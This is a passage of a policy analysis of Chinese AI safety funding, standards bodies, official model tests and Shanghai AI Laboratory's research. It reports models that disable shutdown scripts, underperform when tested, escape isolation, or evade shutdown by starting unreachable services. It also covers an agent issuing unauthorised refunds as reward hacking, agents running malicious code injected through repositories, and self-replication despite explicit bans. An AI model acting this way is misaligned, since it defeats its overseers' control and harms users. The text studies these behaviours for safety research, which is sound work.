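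These were policy documents, and a city's AI plan does not commit anyone to spending a particular sum. Beijing and Shanghai also have their own natural science funds, which issued new calls in September 2026. But cities probably matter more through the laboratories they support, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, because a laboratory with its own budget can start a safety project without waiting for a funding guide that mentions one.

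### What a grant number in a paper proves

Under the rules of these programmes, an NSFC grant listed in a paper on deceptive agents usually does not mean that the Chinese state ordered research on that topic.

Applications for NSFC's 2025 explainable AI round closed on 20 March 2025, two months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and the larger projects run from January 2026 to December 2029. A paper from the last year of such a project will probably test models that didn't exist when the professor applied, for failures that nobody had yet seen. The research directions are also so broad that the same grant for work on chain-of-thought could lead to a method for making models reason better or to evidence that their reasoning is misleading.

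Many papers cite ordinary NSFC grants, for which professors propose their own topics, so the state approved these topics but did not choose them. Funders also expect publications, which gives researchers a reason to list grants that contributed little to a paper.

Some safety work has no dedicated funding. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who works on interpretability, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough money for it, especially from industry. He said many researchers relied on self-motivation and gave their own time. A researcher in that position who also holds a grant for another subject may well acknowledge it on a safety paper, because the grant paid for the computers or the students.

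A grant number from the National AI Major Program's hallucination task would be much stronger evidence that the state asked for the research, because the state wrote that topic, set the accuracy figures and will check them. Even so, at least four-fifths of the budget came from elsewhere. Readers can check whether the state asked for a paper's research by finding the guide behind its grant number and seeing whether it includes the paper's subject.

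### How much of the money is for safety

At the start of 2024, Concordia AI judged that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, whether through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilot schemes. Prominent Chinese figures wanted much more. In November 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were among the Chinese academics who signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. The same month, Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, proposed that 10% of capital go to it.

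These proposals measure different things. A laboratory that moved a fifth of its researchers to safety but gave them very little computing power would meet Lee's standard and fail the other two. Spending a third of the budget on safety is easy if *anquan* includes content filters and data protection.

Safety's share of the 2026 calls is far below a third. In the National AI Major Program's open round, at most three of the 43 projects, about 7%, are on safety. By number of projects that isn't far below Zhang's 10%, but the two computing projects may cost far more than the three safety projects, which are software toolkits, so safety's share of the money could be much smaller. NSFC's explainable AI programme has no project this year that is mainly about safety, though a loose definition might include its world-model project.

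Concordia AI's judgement is somewhat out of date. A top-level state science programme now has a safety task with targets, competing teams and a place in a larger platform. By Concordia AI's account, that is more than the government plans of 2023 contained. The task is mainly about whether scientists can rely on what a model tells them, so it isn't a major investment in frontier safety. The state-backed laboratories, which don't depend on these calls, are stronger evidence of a change since 2024. ChinaTalk concluded in October 2026 that there is still basically no money for independent groups.

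Total Chinese state spending on AI safety is unknown because the public calls omit several of the figures needed to calculate it. The National AI Major Program's guide doesn't give the budget for the round, the state's share of it or the value of the three safety projects. The word "open" in the round's title suggests that the programme may also assign projects without open competition, and these would not appear in a public guide. NSFC gives amounts for each project in its explainable AI programme but doesn't label any of the money as safety funding, so an outsider has to decide what to count. Any figure for the total is therefore an estimate, and it depends heavily on whether its author counts work like the hallucination task as safety research.

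## Standards, official tests and regulators' priorities

Government bodies also create demand for safety research without funding it. When officials require a product to pass a safety check before launch, they decide what the check covers, and the company will pay its own engineers, a university group or an outside vendor to get the product through.

### What a public service has to pass

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules were in force, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

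The company does much of the testing itself, against the 2024 standard that CSET translated. It must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes political questions.

The cap on refusals creates a research problem. A model that refused anything remotely sensitive would avoid bad answers but exceed the cap, so companies need models that can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones that look similar. This problem is closely related to the work on jailbreaks in Concordia AI's database.

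But these tests only assess answers to questions. None gives the model a password or an inbox, so an agent that wipes its user's files could still pass. China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, also focused on current harms, as Concordia AI noted at the time.

The state also asks little of frontier developers. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to a summary of her interview in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. That fits the account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*,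 which describes people in Chinese industry as still worrying mostly about issues like chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright.

### TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

Every September since 2024, the standards committee TC260 has published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a possible preview of future standards and regulations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding AI rules since its 2023 rules, and it keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

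In a state television interview that appeared in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the same university as Zhang, called the framework a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Companies therefore have good reason to treat it as advance notice of how regulators may assess them.

TC260 has warned about loss of control since version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024. It wrote then that it couldn't rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things, and it made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its principles. Outlook India reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to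 human survival. All of this predates OpenClaw, and version 1.0 also predates DeepSeek-R1.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. TC260 then invited experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework directly created work for researchers, because a system can't be graded until someone decides how to measure its intelligence.

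TC260 first gave agents and robots their own headings in version 3.0, which it released on 14 September 2026. Wen attributed the change to the shift, since late 2025, from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. Version 2.0 had already covered agents to some extent, since a legal article, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, took part of its definition of an agent from it.

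The section on agents in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. An appendix on managing agents from start to finish calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, for a human to approve high-risk actions, and for the operator to revoke a retired agent's credentials and clear up its leftover processes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares this to personnel management.

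TC260 lists uncooperative behaviour separately, as a flaw of models themselves, alongside hallucination. It warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on working, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test. Other models broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve a test score, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. TC260 names no model or developer.

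In two years, loss of control went from a risk TC260 couldn't rule out to one with reported cases. This makes it much easier to study, because a laboratory can test whether a model disables its own shutdown script, while it's hard to design a test for a sudden leap in intelligence.

The framework is less useful as a guide to what researchers should do first, because it covers so much that almost any research group could truthfully claim its project fits. TC260 counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, since they can cut off the supply of chips and software. According to OhmyNews, the framework also covers threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. Its stated top priority is promoting innovation.

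Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026) quotes both officials. Companies will probably have to pay for their own assessments and the third-party checks.

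Senior officials differ on which AI risks matter most. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The same month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article listing six risks from AI. He put political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Loss of control isn't among the six, so researchers who study it are more likely to find official interest at the CAC than at the security ministry.

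### The AI safety working group

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly through a group for emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9), chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

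Three of the four vice-chairs work for bodies concerned with cybersecurity or policing, and none works for a university or a model developer. People with these backgrounds are likely to see an agent first as something an attacker can hijack.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China. Four days later TC260 published six priority areas for 2026:

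- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Neither loss of control nor biological or chemical misuse has its own entry. Work on agents or guardrails could cover some of these topics, but a group that wanted to write a standard for detecting deceptive models would have to fit it under one of these headings.

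TC260's 90-page report on agents, published that spring, shows what it meant by the agent priority. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are operational, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

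The report proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority for the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first, and others cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the classification of uses. Each depends on unfinished technical work. For example, a standard for testing agents needs tests that give similar results in different laboratories, which is difficult because an agent may do the same task differently each time.

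Drafting also gives members some influence. Concordia AI, which is concerned about frontier risks, reported in its newsletter that it had joined WG9. This makes one of the main outside sources of information on the working group a member of it.

By September, work had begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would create far more demand than a voluntary framework.

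### CAICT's tests

CAICT relies more on reputation than on compulsion. In its 2026 round, companies register their products, CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tested products include coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. Phone makers that want a certificate have a reason to fix whatever the test measures.

CAICT's AI safety benchmark, launched in April 2024, included tests for an "appeal for power" and for hostility to humanity. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered more ordinary problems, such as hallucination. All 15 models in one test hallucinated at a rate above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

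A separate test, with results released in July 2025, covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Full results followed in November. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

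Ding first concluded that CAICT's testing had shrunk since 2024, but he had missed the coding tests and later corrected himself. Those tests are relevant to a frontier risk because they measure how much a model helps an amateur attacker. However, the 2024 questions about power-seeking no longer appeared in the published results.

CAICT named the three companies but did not say which model got which rating. Eleven models were rated medium or high and only six came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been in that group. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that a bad score does little harm to their public reputation and that university researchers can't check CAICT's findings on a particular model.

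CAICT has also studied reasoning models, mainly as a content problem. With the fintech company Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. Both findings are useful, but CAICT treats the chain of reasoning as more text to check for harmful content and doesn't address whether it reveals what the model is actually doing.

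In a 58-page report of November 2025, CAICT proposed that governments prioritize risks by scoring the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks by chatbots in some industries a medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature, though the harm is fairly low. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence medium-to-low, because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature.

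This method almost inevitably ranks frontier risks low, because a danger from systems that don't exist yet will score low on likelihood and maturity, and even an extreme score for severity leaves it in the lower half. That may be reasonable for a ministry institute deciding what to test this year, but it's a poor way to decide what to research, because research has to start before the technology matures. CAICT seems to have partly recognised this, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. AI Safety in China pointed out that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

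Eleven weeks later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. The new version added tests for frontier safety (self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), for particular industries such as energy and finance, and for agents and agent platforms. CAICT had just ranked one of the added risks medium-to-low, which suggests that the ranking didn't determine what it would test.

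CAICT's new benchmark includes frontier tests, but CAICT hasn't yet run them or published scores. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China couldn't tell when the frontier tests would follow. Until CAICT publishes scores for those tests, companies have little commercial reason to prepare for them.

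### OpenClaw and the order of events

The agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026, and its case is the best available test of whether official concern leads to research.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February | Thirteen Chinese companies sign agent safety commitments led by the AI Industry Alliance |
| 5 February | The industry ministry's vulnerability database warns of security risks in some OpenClaw versions |
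| 10 February | CAICT adds agents to its benchmark |
| Mid-March | CNCERT warns of hidden instructions, malicious plugins and misread requests; the Ministry of State Security publishes a safety guide a week later |
| 20 March | TC260 announces its AI safety working group |
| By about mid-April | Several research teams have published work on OpenClaw |
| 4 April | TC260 names agent safety among its six priorities |
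| 8 May | The CAC and other agencies issue opinions on agents |

The warnings reached far beyond specialists. The security ministry titled its guide "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on OpenClaw's nickname, and the topic got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times.

The research included a security framework from Tsinghua and Ant Group, an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, and a vulnerability disclosure with a patch from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University.

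The early dates in the table don't fit a chain of causes. Companies signed their commitments at about the time of the first warning, and CAICT could hardly have redesigned its benchmark in the five days after it. Chinese bodies were also already drafting an industry standard for the security of the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and a national standard for agent security, so official interest in agents didn't start with OpenClaw.

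The dates also do not show that the warnings caused the papers. OpenClaw was popular and had obvious flaws, so researchers had reason to study it without a warning, and they may have begun before CNCERT issued one. Better evidence would be a project that a team started at the request of a ministry or standards committee, or a clear jump in Chinese papers on agents compared with foreign ones over the same months.

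CAICT, an official institute, itself did some of the research behind the vulnerability disclosure. Wei Kai of CAICT is also a vice-chair of WG9. One institute can therefore help find a flaw, test products for it and help write the standard against it, without a grant call.

The evidence of official influence is strongest for practical security work. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw, and the AI Industry Alliance tested cloud platforms that host the agent. AI Safety in China judged that the OpenClaw episode would probably speed up work already under way on agent standards, which seems right.

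The May opinions are harder to attribute to OpenClaw. They came three months after the first warning, and several agencies had to agree on them, so drafting may well have begun before that warning. They divide the risks of agents into those inside the system, those from its supply chain and those that arise in use. As policy, they don't create a new penalty for each failure, but companies already face liability under existing law. According to lawyers writing in Mondaq, a company whose agent follows a hidden instruction and leaks customer data could face claims under cybersecurity, data protection and contract law. If it hasn't limited the agent's permissions or kept proper logs, it may struggle to defend itself. This gives companies a reason to pay for research on permissions and hidden instructions, with or without official warnings about OpenClaw.

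Nearly all of this demand is for protection against attackers and mistakes. The OpenClaw warnings did little to draw attention to the separate problem of agents that deliberately deceive their users.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA creates much less demand. In 2025 it was a network with no staff or budget of its own, and it mainly represented China abroad. Its members, such as CAICT, test models under their own names, whereas the British AI Security Institute employs its own testers.

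It's unclear whether CnAISDA has since acquired staff or money. AI Safety in China's account of the official response to OpenClaw doesn't mention it, and *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the government's announcement of version 3.0, doesn't name it among the drafters. These omissions are weak evidence, because the announcement names only two of the bodies involved and CnAISDA's members may have contributed separately. But a researcher in China who wants to know what officials will test next can learn more from CAICT and TC260.

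## Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, tests other developers' models, and has co-written guidelines on how AI developers should manage severe risks. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

### Organisation, people and money

Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory at the city's World AI Conference in 2020. Besides supporting industry, it aims to become a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Tang Xiao'ou, its director until he died in late 2023, had founded SenseTime, a computer-vision company that the US government sanctioned over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. Some people have worked at both the laboratory and SenseTime, though the review did not try to count them. Zhou, a longtime IBM researcher who also has a post at Tsinghua,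 had taken over as director by mid-2024.

The Shanghai city government is the laboratory's only confirmed backer. The review bases this on a municipal plan for AI algorithms covering 2021 to 2023 but gives no amount. In July 2024 the city and the laboratory announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which looked like a possible bid to become China's official AI safety institute. CnAISDA claimed that role seven months later.

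The laboratory's February 2026 risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 authors, including Zhou, and acknowledges eight other people. At least 29 people therefore contributed to this one project, and the laboratory as a whole is surely much larger. The command log from one of the report's experiments shows agents copying software from an address that appears to belong to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The laboratory therefore probably rents some of its computing from ByteDance, whose models it tests.

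Much of the laboratory's safety research comes from its Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, while other teams build the InternLM models. But the center also has a platform for training safe reasoning models and a reasoning model of its own, and staff from several departments worked on the February report.

Safety testing at the laboratory began before Zhou arrived. OpenCompass, its platform for ranking language models, dates from July 2023 and mostly measures ability, but includes a few safety benchmarks. MM-SafetyBench, from November 2023, showed that a model is more likely to explain how to make a bomb if the user attaches a picture of one. Its 13 scenarios came from OpenAI's usage policy and all concern what users might do with a model. The laboratory's later work focuses much more on what models themselves might do, such as deceive people or copy themselves. This shift coincided with Zhou's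 arrival, but also with the spread of reasoning models and agents.

### The AI-45° law

Zhou presented his "AI-45° law" at the 2024 World AI Conference. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou as last author, sets it out in full. The "law" is a recommendation that capability and safety rise at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. The authors think AI is currently far below this line, and they call AI in this state "crippled AI".

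Below the line they mark two kinds of danger. Red lines stand for catastrophic outcomes, and the paper takes its five from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists:

- autonomous replication or improvement
- power-seeking
- help with developing weapons
- cyberattacks
- deception

Yellow lines are early warnings. A model below them needs only basic testing, and a model above them needs stricter proof that it is safe.

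The paper also ranks research methods in three layers. The bottom layer fits a model to examples of human values, through methods such as fine-tuning and unlearning. The middle layer lets people inspect and correct a model's reasoning, through human feedback or interpretability. In the top layer, a model would weigh the consequences of its choices and work out what would have happened had it chosen differently. Yang and colleagues place the laboratory's InternLM, along with Llama and Qwen, at the lowest of five levels of trustworthiness, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 one level higher.

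This strongly favours training methods that improve safety and ability together, and tests that measure how close a model is to a yellow or red line. Safeguards that make a model less useful are much less attractive, and the paper criticises guardrails added after training for having this effect.

A developer below the line can return to it by improving safety faster or by building capability more slowly. Yang and colleagues discuss only improving safety faster. Their governance measures are managing AI over its whole lifecycle, balancing the interests of different groups, directing AI towards social good, and treating safety as a global public good. They want governance to keep developers from crossing red lines, but they don't say whether a developer that gets close to one should stop training.

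The graph also has no units. Capability has benchmarks, but there is no agreed measure of safety. The angle of a line depends on the scale of its axes, so anyone can move a lagging model onto the line by stretching the safety axis. Keeping safety level with capability may also not be enough, because a model that is twice as capable may need far more than twice the safeguards. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the graph resembles one from METR, an American evaluation group, but METR wanted safeguards to stay sufficiently *ahead* of capability. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph that adopts Zhou's law, holds by contrast that neither should persistently outpace the other. Taken literally, that would make it a fault for safety to stay well ahead.

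Officials like the law, presumably because it calls for more safety without calling for less growth. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at China's state planning agency, praised it at the 2025 World AI Conference as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. Labenz calls it the organising idea of Chinese AI safety, but he also found that Chinese models are visibly below the line and that people in the field hardly dispute this. If training carries on as before anyway, the law isn't constraining anyone.

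### Training safety and reasoning together

SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles images as well as text, is the laboratory's attempt to show that a developer can follow the line in practice. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes training the model in two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage improves its general abilities. The second trains it for safety and ability at the same time, with a set of verifiers scoring its answers against several principles.

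The developers conclude that safety and capability can improve together, but only if the underlying model is already strong. This contradicts the common view that one comes at the other's expense.

On Zhou's graph, the first stage increases only the model's capability, and the second increases both capability and safety. This is close to the pattern that Yang and colleagues criticize in the rest of the industry, where safety has to catch up with capability. The order may make technical sense, because a weak model can't reason well about why a request is dangerous. But a developer that stopped after the first stage, perhaps to meet a launch date, would have a more capable model that was no safer.

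Training of this kind may also teach a model to write reasoning that only looks safe. The developers looked for evidence of a "safety mindset" in the model's internal representations, which is a better check than reading what it writes. They also favour concise reasoning, arguing that a model that writes more has more chances to go wrong. However, people who supervise a model by reading its reasoning would then have less to read.

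The programme also has a more mathematical side. SafeWork-V1 tries to prove properties of code that AI agents write. Labenz notes that R²AI, a September 2025 paper on "resistant and resilient" AI with Zhou as last author, cites the Western agenda Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph.

### The risk framework and its tests

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It gives developers of general-purpose models guidelines for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks, and it sets warning thresholds and red lines in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research that escapes control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it covers where a model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which model ability makes the harm possible. Concordia AI calls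 it China's first comprehensive framework of this kind, but as a co-author it is not a neutral source.

The framework resembles those of American developers, but it is guidance for others, while a company's own framework is at least a promise about its own behaviour. Labenz found that Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul never published frameworks of their own. His best guess is that both companies and officials regard standards as the government's job. If so, a state-backed laboratory is a natural author. Concordia AI has since written a second framework with the developer Z.ai, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for models whose weights anyone can download.

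The laboratory also published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied the first framework to 18 models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. On deception and self-replication, most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

Version 1.5, by Liu and colleagues, is dated 15 February 2026. It covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, and updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. In the cyber tests, the models had limited success in 17 new, harder scenarios, so the team judged the threat of autonomous high-level attacks to be low. In the deception work, mixing as little as 1–5% bad data into the training data made a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

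The agent experiments are the most useful part of the report. In one, the team gave 11 models a record of earlier cases, with the feedback that each action had earned, and then a new request. The experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, none of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were unsafe without the record, but all of them were with it. A typical failure was to offer an unauthorised refund because refunds had earned good feedback in earlier cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field. The unsafe responses are a form of reward hacking that occurs without further training, and testing models on one question at a time would miss it.

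The percentages may not be fully reliable. If the 40 cases were split evenly, each percentage is based on ten cases. The judge was an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models it judged included a newer Gemini.

Another experiment tested whether agents would use code from online repositories in which attackers had hidden malicious instructions. Across 371 cases, the models used the code between 82% and 95% of the time. When the team added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, the rate fell to about 3% for the Claude and Gemini models and to 21% for GPT-5.2. It stayed at 60% or more for every Chinese model in the retest and was 70% for xAI's Grok-4. ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS did not improve.

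The team also ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let them rewrite their own instruction files. It then tested four models against 30 attacks, with and without one set of instructions rewritten by an agent running on MiniMax's model. With the rewritten instructions, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for one model, from 7 to 4 for another, from 11 to 10 for a third and from 1 to 0 for the fourth. Liu and colleagues concluded that this kind of self-modification doesn't make agents less safe. One instruction file and 30 attacks are thin evidence for that conclusion, and for two of the models the difference was a single attack. The team also found that 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety, so the agents may have become more cautious just because safety was discussed unusually often there.

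The date of this test is relevant to whether official concern drives research. The laboratory's evaluation period ended on 31 January, and the first official warning about OpenClaw came on 5 February. If the OpenClaw test fell within the evaluation period, the laboratory was studying these agents before any Chinese agency had warned about them.

### Agents that copy themselves

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied self-replication, which is part of the first item on the law's list of red lines. All four authors list Shanghai AI Laboratory as their affiliation. Earlier experiments, including one at Fudan University, had tested whether a model could copy itself when told to. Zhang and colleagues examined whether an agent would copy itself unprompted during an ordinary job.

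They put each agent in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, software that runs copies of a program across many machines. As traffic rose, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds. Starting more copies of itself was an obvious way to do this, though the instructions never mentioned it. The team tested 21 models with ten trials each.

Starting one extra copy to handle a rush is part of an agent's job, so the team also recorded the total number of copies over all ten trials and the *overuse rate*, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task needed. The risk score is the share of trials with any copying, multiplied by the average of the overuse rate and the rescaled total number of copies.

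| Model | Trials with copying | Trials with overuse | Copies in ten trials | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 66 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 100% | 100% | 44 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 100% | 80% | 38 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0.05 |

All of these models copied themselves every time, so a test of ability alone could not have told them apart. Zhang and colleagues improve on earlier work by also testing whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. They report that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

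That phrase overstates what they measured. They define self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and software onto other machines without human supervision. In this test, the agent used a routine command to run more copies of a service it was managing on the cluster. Doing that too often wastes money and could crowd out other services, but it is very different from an agent escaping.

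The score also has problems. Calculated backwards from the published figures, the rescaled total is about 0.1 for 20 copies and already close to its maximum of 1 for 27. GPT-4o therefore scores 0.55 after overusing in one trial out of ten, while the smaller Qwen3-8b scores only 0.60 after overusing in five.

A follow-up test produced a more worrying result. The team deliberately gave four models conflicting instructions, telling them to do the same job without using the cluster's resources. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini mostly stopped, but Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials despite the ban. Because it made no more copies than before, its risk score would still be about 0.05, the same as for an agent that followed its instructions exactly.

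Reasoning seemed to help, though the difference was small. With reasoning switched on, both Qwen3 models overused in two fewer trials out of ten, but QwQ-32b, another reasoning model from Alibaba, overused in every trial.

Version 1.5 of the risk report includes a harsher scenario, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service that this process couldn't reach in seven trials out of ten, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in five. Liu and colleagues call this an "escape". But under its instructions, the agent's primary mission was to keep the service available, so escaping was also the way to complete the task. The 21 models in this part of the report don't include any of the 13 newer ones covered elsewhere in it.

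Evidence on autonomous replication is still thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case for it as "speculative", with one study weakly in favour and one weakly against.

### Builder, examiner and standard-setter

One argument for having a single institution do all this is its expertise and computing resources. Testing whether an agent copies itself requires a working cluster, and training safety and reasoning together requires large models and people who know how to train them. A university group would struggle to do either on this scale. Staff who have seen a benchmark give misleading results are also more likely to write a good standard than officials who have only read about benchmarks.

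The laboratory can also get its work used. It leads a safety evaluation group under a CAC-managed association, whose members include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Tsinghua and Fudan. In 2023 its assistant director, Qiao Yu, began leading a national standards group on large models. If the laboratory finds a new way for agents to fail, it can raise the problem directly with companies that build them.

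Zhou's laboratory studies both deception and self-replication, but neither is among the 2026 priorities of the working group he chairs, so he apparently can't simply turn the laboratory's research agenda into national standards.

The objection to the laboratory is that nobody independent checks its work. It helped to set the thresholds in the framework, its staff decide whether a model has crossed them, and its director chairs the group that writes official standards. Concordia AI's staff contributed to the first risk report, but version 1.5 credits the organisation only for its earlier help. The laboratory also has ties to companies with a stake in the results. It worked with a police research institute and a subsidiary of SenseTime, the company founded by the laboratory's former director, to draft a guide to testing models that handle images.

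The laboratory shows little sign of protecting Chinese developers. In its experiment with malicious code, the reminder helped all six Chinese models in the retest far less than it helped the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratory named the models when it published these results, whereas CAICT did not reveal which coding model got which rating.

The laboratory's omission of its own models is harder to defend. None of the 13 models in version 1.5 is its own, so readers can learn how often Alibaba's or OpenAI's agents accept malicious code but not how often InternLM does. Leaving its models out means the laboratory doesn't have to grade itself, and they may not be popular enough to be a priority. But the laboratory asks every developer to measure severe risks, so it should measure them in its own models too. It could run the same tests on them, publish the scores, and let Concordia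 AI or a university group repeat the work.

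## Tsinghua, Peking University and the Beijing institutes

In Beijing, university departments, a government-backed institute and a smaller safety institute share the work of building models, testing them and helping to write the standards, all of which a single laboratory does in Shanghai. Some people hold posts in several of the Beijing institutions.

### The Tsinghua units

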